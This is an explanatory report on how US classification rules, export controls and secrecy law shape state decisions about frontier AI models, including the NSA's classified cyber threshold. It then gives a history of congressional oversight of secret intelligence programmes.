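# Secrecy and classified channels in state decisions about advanced AI

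## What makes a state decision secret?

Governments make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that affect people far outside government, including whether a company's newest model goes on sale, who may use it first, whether it may cross a border, and what an army may do with it. As officials have come to treat the most capable models as a national security matter, they have begun to make some of these decisions under secrecy rules that earlier governments wrote for weapons and espionage. A small part of the executive then knows the evidence and the rule behind a decision, but the public and often the legislature do not. The United States has the fullest record of this shift. Since June 2026, the director of its National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, has been responsible for deciding which AI models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability.

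A state decision can be secret in several ways. An official may publish a rule but hide the evidence for it, or announce a decision but hide everything that led to it. Some of the hidden material is legally classified, and some is unclassified but has not been released.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next. The model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In the United States, private companies build these models, which matters a good deal for secrecy law.

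US policy defines a narrower category within this one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Because the test concerns only cyber capability, a model could lead the world in biology and not be covered under this wording. The voluntary framework that followed in August apparently describes the category differently. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Outsiders cannot check how the two descriptions fit together.

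### Who may classify, and what

The executive branch writes most of its own secrecy rules. Congress has passed statutes on parts of the subject, but presidents have acted more regularly, by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first such order in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about the security of military installations and equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* found no sign in the statute's legislative history that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system.

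The main text today is Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official who wants to classify something must meet four conditions:

- The official holds "original classification authority", the power to classify information for the first time.
- The government owns or controls the information, or the information comes from the government or from work done for it.
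- The information falls into one of eight subject categories. These include military plans, intelligence methods, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official reasonably expects disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is in doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

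Few people hold original classification authority. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations for fiscal year 2024, 694 of them at Top Secret level, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. But anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry its marking forward, and needs no original authority to do so. One original decision can therefore determine the markings on thousands of later documents.

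The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Practice is looser than the order requires. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the guides staff use to decide what to classify, drawn from three agencies. Eight were deficient in some required element, and three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much to the user's judgment. The sample is small, but the complaint is an old one inside government, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) treats "chronic overclassification" as an established problem. The board, an official advisory body, cites interviews and an intelligence summary from the 9/11 Commission that remain classified more than two decades after the attacks,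 against the commission's stated wishes.

An official who classifies information must set a date or event that ends the classification. The usual default is ten years, but the official can set up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Even the default is long for AI, since a benchmark result from 2026 could stay secret until 2036, when the model that produced it would be mainly of historical interest.

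The second of the four conditions fits AI least well. A company that trains a model with its own money owns the result, and under Executive Order 13526 the model's danger alone does not make its weights classified. Nuclear information is treated differently. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on its use in producing energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. The encyclopaedia entry *Restricted Data* describes a common reading of "all" under which such information is "born classified" even when no government agency created it. On that reading, a physicist working alone could write down a state secret, while an AI researcher at a private company could not under the ordinary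 rules, unless the work was for the government or had come under its control.

### Who may know

To see a classified document under the 2009 order, a person needs a favourable finding of eligibility (commonly called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know" the particular information. In daily practice, much of the secrecy comes from the last requirement. A person with a Top Secret clearance may read only the Top Secret documents that their own task requires, so two cleared officials in neighbouring offices may know nothing of each other's work.

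Officials can protect some information further by creating a special access programme, a classified programme with its own short list of permitted people. Unless the president authorises otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one: the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy. Unless a statute requires the programme, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules are not enough. The order tells these officials to keep such programmes to "an absolute minimum" and to review each one every year. It also lets an agency head limit access by the overseer, the Information Security Oversight Office, to its director and one employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programmes. The director must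 then check the programme alone, even if its specialists work in a field the director has never studied.

### Four things that can stay hidden

Suppose a company asks the government whether its new model counts as a covered frontier model. NSA staff test the model, and the director decides. At least four things in this process could be secret.

The facts behind the decision are the test results. Hiding them is the easiest kind of secrecy to defend, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system may help someone else do the same.

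The rule is the threshold, and people cannot comply with it or argue that officials misapplied it if they have never seen it. There is still an argument for hiding it too, because a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Legal scholars treat hidden rules as a separate problem. *Secret Law* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, examines them under due process, the statute on publishing federal rules and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records and sue if refused. The article's first principle for reform is that the scope of secret law should not itself be secret.

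A government can test AI models under public rules. In the EU, published articles of the AI Act allow the AI Office to demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the contrast between this and the American order "the heart of the matter". It argues that state access to models can be legitimate, but that the American version rests on criteria outsiders cannot see.

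A state can also keep the decision itself secret. The June 2026 order does not require anyone to announce that a model has been designated, so the public could know the whole procedure without knowing whether any particular model had been designated.

Finally, the government might hide the existence of the programme. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that requested records exist if their existence is itself classified.

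### Annexes, unpublished rules and company secrets

Governments usually hide part of a rule in a classified annex, a secret part of a directive or law whose main text is public. Executive Order 13526 encourages a version of this, on the reasonable ground that a few secret paragraphs should not keep a whole document secret. Congress also uses classified annexes. The House's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* has a section headed "Classified schedule of authorizations". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51* has a classified annex alongside the published total of the National Intelligence Program budget request, $81.9 billion.

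Both recent presidential memoranda on AI and national security use an annex. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by Joe Biden, announced an annex and named one subject it covers, countering adversaries' use of AI. Its replacement under Donald Trump, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), promised an annex within 90 days "to address sensitive national security issues" but didn't name a subject.

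A rule can also be unclassified and still unavailable to the public. The clearest example is the voluntary review framework of August 2026. The June order classified the benchmarking but not the framework, and observers expected to read the framework. An official told reporters for Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. Withholding an unclassified rule is easier for the government than classifying it, because officials don't have to describe the damage that publication would cause and the secrecy has no end date. Controlled Unclassified Information falls between classification and this kind of withholding. It covers unclassified material that agencies must still safeguard, such as private, law enforcement or proprietary business information.

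Companies are another source of secrecy, as the business part of that category suggests. A developer has its own reasons to hide how it trained a model and where the model fails, even if no government is interested. Under the White House's June order, government access to a covered model comes with terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A test result could therefore be both classified and a trade secret. Declassifying it would remove the state's objection to publication but not the company's. When a journalist asks for the result, the state and the company could each say the other is responsible for withholding it.

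### Shallow and deep secrets

While these distinctions concern what is hidden, *Deep Secrecy*, by the law scholar David Pozen (2010), classifies secrets by how much outsiders know about the hiding. An agency's photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows the agency is withholding them but not what they show, and a deep secret if nobody outside has any idea that the agency holds such evidence. Most secrets lie between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it.

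The idea of deep secrecy comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who in 1988 applied it to private dealings such as contracts. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later applied it to the state. They argued that citizens who know of a secret can at least challenge its keepers, whereas a deep secret leaves them at the keepers' mercy. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that it is hard for people requesting records to ask for a document they do not know exists. Pozen accepts that depth can be useful to those who keep a secret, and that there are good arguments for much state secrecy, but finds deep secrets far harder to justify than shallow ones.

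By this measure, the known American secrets about AI are mostly shallow, because anyone can read that a threshold, an annex and a framework exist. The 2026 annex is slightly deeper than the 2024 annex because it has no stated subject. These examples are little evidence of how common deep secrets are, since a deep secret enters the public record only when it is no longer deep.

### Five decisions about frontier models

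State decisions about advanced AI fall into five kinds: release, access, export, military use and state-run development. Release decisions concern whether and when a model reaches the public. The June order offers a voluntary review and rules out a licensing requirement. Access decisions concern who gets a model early. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know who was on the list of "trusted partners". Export decisions concern foreigners' use of a model. RUSI recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, amid a dispute over a possible way around their safeguards. NSPM-11 covers military use and state-run development, and lets agencies develop AI internally where commercial products are inadequate.

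Late in 2026, American practice on each looked roughly like this:

| Decision | Facts behind it | Rule applied | Decision itself | Existence of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Classified test results, shared with developers "as appropriate" | Classified threshold, unpublished framework | No duty to announce a designation | Public |
| Access | Unpublished | Unpublished | List of partners unpublished | Public |
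| Export | Disputed flaw, known in outline | Known from general wording in the order to Anthropic | Public in the Anthropic case | Public |
| Military use | Officials may classify them as military plans or operations | Public memorandum, classified annex | Officials may classify it | Public in general; particular programmes may be secret |
| State-run development | Officials may classify them from the start | Public memorandum, classified annex | Officials may classify it | Partly public; particular programmes may be secret |

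State-run development allows the most secrecy. When a company builds a model, its staff, investors and customers know it exists. The government can classify only what it owns, commissions or controls, and a model that an agency builds for itself meets that condition from the first day of training. Officials could place the work in a special access programme. If the existence of the records were also classified, the agency could respond to a FOIA request by refusing to confirm or deny that they exist.

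## How does calling AI a national security matter change who decides?

Classification rules govern who may read a document. Calling an issue a national security matter can also change which officials decide it, what procedure they must follow and whether a court can review the decision.

### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations call this change securitisation. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with standing, usually a political leader, presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts this. The leader can then justify measures that people would reject in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. The three scholars generally preferred to keep issues in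 ordinary politics, where opponents can argue over them.

Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, finds signs of securitisation in the vocabulary and institutions around frontier AI. People now routinely refer to AI models as "capabilities". Britain put "security" into the name of its AI institute, and the United States turned its own testing body towards national security. Hurel accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, but objects that a small group now decides who may use the models. Companies could also suffer because, without a shared standard, each one has to negotiate with the government alone. A company that the government has just punished is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request.

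The June 2026 order fits this pattern because it chose the NSA to judge models. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order could have given that task to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In the theory of Buzan and his colleagues, leaders break free of the normal rules. US officials seldom need to, because Congress wrote the exceptions into ordinary statutes years ago. An official who makes the required finding automatically gets a different procedure, and the audience that has to accept the finding may be a single department.

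### The ordinary procedure and its exceptions

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how federal agencies make rules. Its rulemaking section, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency to publish a notice of a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and either give its terms or describe the issues. Anyone interested can send in comments, which the agency must consider before issuing the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The agency must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, may skip the notice and the wait, but it must publish its reasons.

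People harmed by an agency rule can sue, and a court must set the rule aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Claussen and Meyer (2025) report in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* that courts set aside agency action in 192 of 246 challenges during the first Trump administration, mostly for faulty procedure or arbitrary reasoning.

The APA does not require public notice and comment to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) tried to widen this exception greatly by determining that every federal effort to control the movement of people, goods, services, data or technology across US borders is a foreign affairs function. That would easily cover sending model weights to a data centre abroad. Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject the claim, because Congress did not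 mean to exempt every agency action with a foreign element from public procedure, and judges decide for themselves how far the exception reaches. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, also finds that courts have narrowed the exception over time. Even where it applies, it removes only the notice and comment stage, and a court can still review the finished rule.

### Export controls

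Export control law removes the public stage of rulemaking and most judicial review. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department restricts exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. Almost everything the department does under the act is exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking procedure and its provisions on judicial review. The president must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but this requirement does not cover a decision about one company.

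The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately. Commerce has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government does not make the letters public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, although public restrictions often follow. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter.

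ECRA does require a public notice and comment period when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that need controls, according to the text on FindLaw. But the same section allows interim controls, and Commerce cited that provision in its letter to Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little a court can do about an export control decision. Commerce had accused a Chinese textile company of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, its public list of foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports. The company denied the accusation and also argued that the section creating the list refers to a policy on weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human rights.

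Because ECRA rules out APA review, the company had to show that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. This requires showing that the agency plainly violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", not just that it made an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. The judges compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football, and rejected this one. They added that national security and foreign policy call for extra deference. They also doubted that such a suit could be used to enforce Commerce's own regulations, including the one that requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The judges did not decide the company's separate constitutional claim about due process. Even Moloney (2025), who wants to protect Commerce's power to list companies, writes that the listings often lack transparency.

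This narrow review matters for AI because it is unclear whether export law covers the use of a model at all. Rozenshtein thinks the law fits model weights most clearly, since they are the technology itself. But a customer who queries a hosted model never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy. The essay finds this argument weak because the regulations already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can partly recover the original code from it.

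In an ordinary case, a judge would choose the better reading of "export", because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes themselves and not simply accept an agency's reasonable reading. But that decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and the Export Control Reform Act excludes APA review, so the Commerce Department could win even if its reading is the weaker one.

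### Records, evidence and deference

FOIA's first exemption covers records that an executive order allows officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign policy, if the records "are in fact properly classified". The executive therefore writes the standard that a judge later applies. Congress added the requirement of proper classification in 1974, after the Supreme Court held in *EPA v. Mink* that judges could not review whether a classification was justified. Judges may now inspect the records in private, but they usually give great weight to an agency's sworn account of the harm that release would cause.

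Export files are also protected even when they are not classified. Under the U.S. Code, the government withholds information it obtains in connection with licence applications and enforcement, unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest.

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold relevant evidence that the other side in a lawsuit could normally demand. The Supreme Court set out the privilege's modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), when it upheld the government's refusal to give an accident report to the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash. The head of the department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security, and should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show that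 it does. A plaintiff who cannot prove a case without the secret evidence will lose.

Judges also defer out of caution. In a 1948 opinion quoted by Donohue, the Supreme Court called it "intolerable" for courts without the relevant information to nullify executive actions based on secret intelligence. The Court took a similar view of security clearances in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Decisions that the president makes personally fall outside the Administrative Procedure Act, though courts can still review whether they are constitutional.

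Donohue nevertheless warns against assuming that security agencies are exempt from the APA. Hundreds of national security cases involve the act, and agencies lose some of them. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that the process for contesting a place on the No Fly List violated the APA, and the government changed the process. Congress can also require review. When the secretary of state designates a group as a foreign terrorist organisation, the group can challenge the designation in court under a standard close to the APA's, and the judges consider classified information that the government submits. A security label alone therefore does not keep a dispute out of court, though Congress separately chose to keep most export control disputes out.

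### One restriction, two routes

Suppose a company is about to release a model that officials believe can find and exploit flaws in banking software, and the officials want to keep it from foreign users. For the ordinary route, suppose also that Congress has passed the law Rozenshtein calls for, which sets standards for restricting frontier models, and has assigned a civilian agency to apply them.

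The agency publishes a proposed rule covering all models with this ability. Everyone learns of it at the same time, including the company's rivals and criminals who might want to rob a bank. Anyone can object. The company might dispute the tests, and a bank in Toronto might say it planned to use the model to repair its own software. The agency keeps the comments in a file, which is normally public, and must consider them before it publishes the final rule and its reasons.

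If the company sues, a judge checks the agency's reasons against the file and can strike down the rule. The judgment adds to the public record. Some of the evidence may still be secret, since the agency could rely on classified test results. The process could also take many months, during which the model might do its damage. The agency could claim good cause to act at once, but it would have to publish an explanation.

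When AI is treated as a national security matter, Commerce officials read a classified assessment of a model and decide that its export needs a licence. Outsiders cannot object because they do not know that the officials are considering this, and the only record is a government file.

Commerce then sends the company an "is informed" letter, and the restriction applies at once. The company may not learn all the reasons, and the bank in Toronto knows only that it cannot use the model. The U.S. Code lets the government set up a system for giving firms classified export control information and grant clearances to people responsible for compliance, but the engineer who could best rebut the tests may not be among those cleared.

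The company can now object in private or apply for a licence. The bank could also write to the Commerce Department, but it would not know what to argue against. The government can withhold the licence application and the department's answer under FOIA even if neither is classified.

The company can sue, but under ECRA it would have to prove an extreme error or a constitutional violation, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege over the assessment. The government could also lift the restriction before a judge rules. A customer's suit over the June 2026 directive ended without a ruling on that question. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit was dismissed after international access returned.

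Whether the public learns of a letter then depends largely on the company that received it. The company can announce the letter, as Anthropic did, but one that sells to the government or expects to need a licence soon has good reason to keep quiet.

### The double black box

The two routes differ in how much of the government's reasoning outsiders can see. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) links this secrecy to the difficulty of understanding AI. National security decisions are a black box because officials classify so much of what leads to them, and AI systems are another because it is difficult to work out how they arrive at a particular result. When a security agency relies on AI, an overseer who gets past the secrecy will still face a system that the agency may not be able to explain.

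Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, describes why government lawyers and Congress may struggle to check the executive's use of AI in national security. The lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, but they will struggle to trace the data behind the algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that they will be eager to look, since both parties see AI as the key to competition with China.

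Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI, but part of the argument also applies when the NSA judges AI, as it does when deciding whether a company's model is covered. A model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools and instructions the testers give it. According to RUSI, the companies acknowledge that many of their evaluations are sensitive to such choices and to noise. Researchers can normally catch a bad test by repeating it, but outsiders cannot repeat a classified test, so a mistake in one is likely to last longer.

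### Missing laws and company secrets

On a rival view, most of the secrecy around AI decisions comes from missing legislation and commercial confidentiality rather than classification. Just Security argues that Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety regulation. On this view, officials use export letters because they have no better tool.

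The review framework also supports this view. Although it is unclassified, the government had still not released it in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed who had access to it among the things outsiders did not know. Companies also keep secrets. Deeks acknowledges that they may be careless or untruthful about their training data, and may resist sharing data and algorithms even with the government.

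Declassifying the NSA's threshold might not have given the public a say in it. Ropes & Gray links the lack of public comment on the benchmarking criteria to their being classified. But the Administrative Procedure Act also exempts "general statements of policy" from its notice-and-comment requirements, and the threshold for a voluntary scheme might well count as one.

The rival view explains the unpublished framework and the hidden list of trusted partners better than Deeks does. It is much weaker at explaining the secrecy of the threshold and the test results, which officials have classified. It also fits export controls poorly, because Congress passed a law on them in 2018 that removed most of the procedural requirements. A new AI statute could do the same, so the lack of a law is only part of the explanation.

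### Lawyers and inspectors inside the agencies

Defenders of the security agencies answer Deeks differently, arguing that the agencies have capable overseers of their own. Their lawyers, inspectors general and civil liberties offices can hold clearances and read files that journalists will not see. An agency lawyer can also stop an operation before it begins, while a judge usually reviews it afterwards. The executive has also written substantive rules for itself. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Biden's 2024 memorandum required annual inventories of high-impact AI systems and gave much of the oversight work to privacy and civil liberties offices.

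Patel's review gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify who decides. The civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources to do their work, and in July 2025 Patel reported sweeping cuts to oversight staff and budgets. The agencies' chief AI officers have to promote the use of AI as well as check that it is safe. Even a well-staffed office would face the problem Deeks describes, because a lawyer cleared to read the file would still lack an explanation of the model's output.

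Internal rules are also easy to abandon. In 2009 the Justice Department promised to send Congress periodic reports on every case in which it invoked the state secrets privilege. It sent one in April 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy About Secrecy*, the department could find no later reports in 2018, and Congress had not demanded any. Biden's rules for national security AI rested on a presidential memorandum, which Trump replaced in June 2026 without needing a vote in Congress.

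## How well have legislatures overseen secret intelligence work?

An act of Congress is harder to undo than a presidential memorandum, and intelligence is the secret work Congress has tried hardest to control by statute. Since the late 1970s, a committee in each chamber has read classified files and questioned officials in closed session. These committees provide the longest record of how much cleared legislators can learn about a secret programme and whether they can change it.

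### From deference to law

For almost three decades after it created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, Congress mostly trusted the agency and did little to supervise it formally. A few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees met its directors informally, in some years only once or twice. Leverett Saltonstall, one of these senators, said in 1956 that the CIA was willing to talk, but that there were things he would rather not know. That year the Senate voted 59 to 27 against creating a joint committee on intelligence modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy.

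Press reports in 1974 about CIA operations against Chile's elected government ended this arrangement. In December Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress. Presidents could therefore no longer plausibly deny knowing about these operations. The reports went to as many as eight committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. This made it easy for the agencies to complain about leaks.

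In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and both chambers opened investigations in 1975. Frank Church's Senate committee interviewed some 800 people. It documented CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, an FBI campaign to disrupt civil rights and anti-war groups, and an NSA programme that had copied millions of private telegrams. Otis Pike's House committee looked more at what intelligence cost and how often it was wrong. Pike fought the executive over documents for months, and the House voted not to publish his committee's report, which leaked anyway. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

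In April 1980 Jimmy Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling either congressional intelligence committee, because he feared a leak. The mission failed. Most committee members accepted this reason, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, saw it as a sign of distrust. He suggested that presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 adopted this idea, letting the president limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. The act also required notice before an operation began and cut the number of committees that had to be notified from eight to two.

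Ronald Reagan soon bypassed the new system. On 17 January 1986 he signed an authorisation for secret missile transfers to Iran and ordered the CIA director, William Casey, not to report it to Congress. Some months later, Casey reportedly signed an agreement promising to notify the Senate committee before a continuing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress learned of the Iranian sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Officials had used some of the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them.

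The reform that followed the Iran-Contra affair took almost five years. George H. W. Bush refused to sign a first version in November 1990. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he objected mainly to a sentence under which any US request for a foreign government or private citizen to act covertly on its behalf would itself count as a covert action. He signed a revised version in August 1991, and it is still the core of the law.

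### How a finding works

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The definition excludes ordinary intelligence gathering, traditional diplomacy and military activity, and law enforcement. Before any agency may spend money on a covert action, the president must sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.

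The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. The finding cannot approve something that has already happened. This rule was aimed at the Reagan White House, which had tried to approve one arms shipment after the fact. The finding must also name every agency taking a significant part and state whether outsiders will be involved. No finding can authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute, and no covert action may aim to influence American politics or media.

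The agencies must also keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of all covert actions, including significant failures. In practice, they must report without being asked and hand over whatever either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an operation. But the duty applies only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters, and the agencies are the first to judge what that covers. Howard Baker, a Republican senator, made sure that the committees had no veto when Congress wrote the 1980 act, and they still have none.

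Normally the president reports a finding to both full intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may notify only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the chair and senior minority member of each committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The president must give written reasons for limiting notice. Since 2010, the president has also had to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access to the finding or send the Gang of Eight a new statement explaining why access is still limited. The president can repeat this step indefinitely.

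A president who gives no advance notice of a covert action must inform the full intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" afterwards. Congressional negotiators said in 1991 that this meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that standard, but that the Constitution allowed him to wait longer. The two sides did not resolve the disagreement.

In practice, the Congressional Research Service reports, notices have often gone to an even smaller group, the "Gang of Four", which includes only the leaders of the two intelligence committees. It found no basis for these notices in statute or committee rules.

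### Surveillance without warrants

In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 appeared to require. Officials first briefed Congress on 25 October, when they told the four committee leaders, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by five Offices of Inspectors General. By June 2002 more than 500 people had clearance for the programme, including only two more members of Congress, according to a leaked NSA document quoted by EFF, a digital rights group.

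The NSA gave members of Congress and their staff about 49 briefings on its warrantless surveillance programme up to January 2007. Only 17 came before the New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005, and the full intelligence committees were not briefed until 2006.

After a briefing on 17 July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. The letter, reproduced in emptywheel's blog post *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), shows that the director of central intelligence, the NSA director and the other three leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees had also taken part in the discussion. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

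The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, said he was "puzzled" by the letter when Rockefeller released it in 2005, and disputed that his colleague had had deep concerns. Other leaders remembered hearing very little. Bob Graham, who was at the first briefing, told CBS News that the changes had seemed "fairly mechanical" (*Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). Michael Hayden, the NSA's director for most of the period, told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress ever suggested stopping the programme. All of these accounts could be honest, since a legislator who hears a technical description once, with no adviser in the room, may neither understand it nor object to it.

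The Gang of Eight met about the programme on 10 March 2004, when the Justice Department was refusing to certify parts of it as lawful. The White House invited no one from the department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was to continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle denied that there had been a consensus. Gonzales had handwritten notes of the meeting, while critics of such briefings complain that members are not allowed to take notes.

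The White House also kept out much of the executive branch. John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel with access to the programme until he left in May 2003, and his supervisor did not know that he was writing opinions on it. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), when the NSA's general counsel asked to read the legal opinion, the vice president's lawyer read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone.

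Yoo's successors soon found serious errors in his legal analysis. He had argued that Congress never meant the surveillance act to restrict the president in wartime, but he did not mention a section that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after a declaration of war. Senior officials prepared to resign, and the White House changed the programme. The most effective check before the leak therefore came from lawyers inside the executive, and it came only after the White House let more of them read the file.

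### The CIA's interrogations

From 2002 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used coercive methods on some of them, in some cases amounting to torture. It briefed the leaders of the Senate committee in September 2002, according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014). The other members learned of the methods only on 6 September 2006, hours before Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons.

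The briefing was also misleading. Dianne Feinstein, who later chaired the committee, told the Senate in the Congressional Record's *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that Hayden, who by then ran the CIA, had presented the methods as minimally harmful and mentioned a "tummy slap". In December 2007 the committee learned from the New York Times that in 2005 the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. Hayden testified that this had been acceptable partly because Congress had never asked for the tapes, but the committee had not known they existed. CIA records later showed that officials had destroyed the tapes shortly after the agency's lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them.

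Hayden then offered the committee the written cables that described the same sessions. Two staff members from each party read them and found that the sessions had been much more brutal than his testimony had indicated. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. Its staff reviewed more than 6.3 million pages and wrote a classified report of about 6,700 pages. On 9 December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of about 500 pages, the *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

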